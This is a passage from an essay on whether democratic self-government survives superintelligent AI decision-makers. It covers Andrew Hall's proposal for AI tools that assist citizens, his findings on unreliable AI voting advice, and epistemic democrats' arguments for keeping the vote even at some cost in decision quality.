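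Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, uses "superintelligence" in another sense. In Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence*, he means tools that help citizens, representatives and institutions understand the world and act more effectively, not a system that solves politics for them.

Part of Hall's case is epistemic. He cites Snyder and Strömberg, who found that where American newspapers covered politics more intensively, voters knew more about their candidates and legislators worked harder. Hall hopes that AI could have the same effect on a larger scale. It might also give each citizen a delegate that watches council meetings and flags decisions that affect them.

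His own experiments show that AI is still far from giving reliable voting advice. In Japan, AI models advised left-wing voters to support the Communist Party, apparently because the models could read the party's website but very little from established newspapers. When he used AI to recommend how to vote on shareholder proposals, small changes in a proposal's wording could reverse the recommendation.

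Hall doesn't argue that citizens equipped with such tools would decide better than the AI would alone. He takes it for granted that people should govern themselves and asks how AI can help them do it. He also thinks that no amount of intelligence can resolve conflicts of values. Much of the essay is about who controls the technology, because a company that ran everybody's delegate could change how it behaved at any time. His concern there is freedom, not accuracy. (He discloses that he is a paid adviser to Meta and to a16z crypto, a venture capital fund.)

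If every citizen had an adviser as capable as a superintelligent decision-maker, the vote would rarely differ from the AI's decision, but citizens could still refuse to follow it.

### Falling back on other values

Many epistemic democrats can accept that a superintelligent decider would make better decisions and still defend the vote, because they never based the case for democracy on good decisions alone. Landemore presents her argument as a supplement to those from fairness and equality, and Estlund denies that knowing better gives anyone the right to rule. A speaker in Deliberative Democracy Digest's *Democracy and Artificial Intelligence* says that the argument for AI holds if democracy is only about the quality of decisions, but not necessarily if it is also about morality and public reason. This position is consistent, and it wasn't invented to escape the problem of AI. But it may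 require accepting worse decisions, a sacrifice that Landemore's original argument promised to avoid. If the AI would choose a better site for the flood barrier, a town that insists on choosing for itself must accept that some streets may flood when the AI's site would have kept them dry. Defenders of the position then have to say how much flooding they would accept for the sake of self-government.
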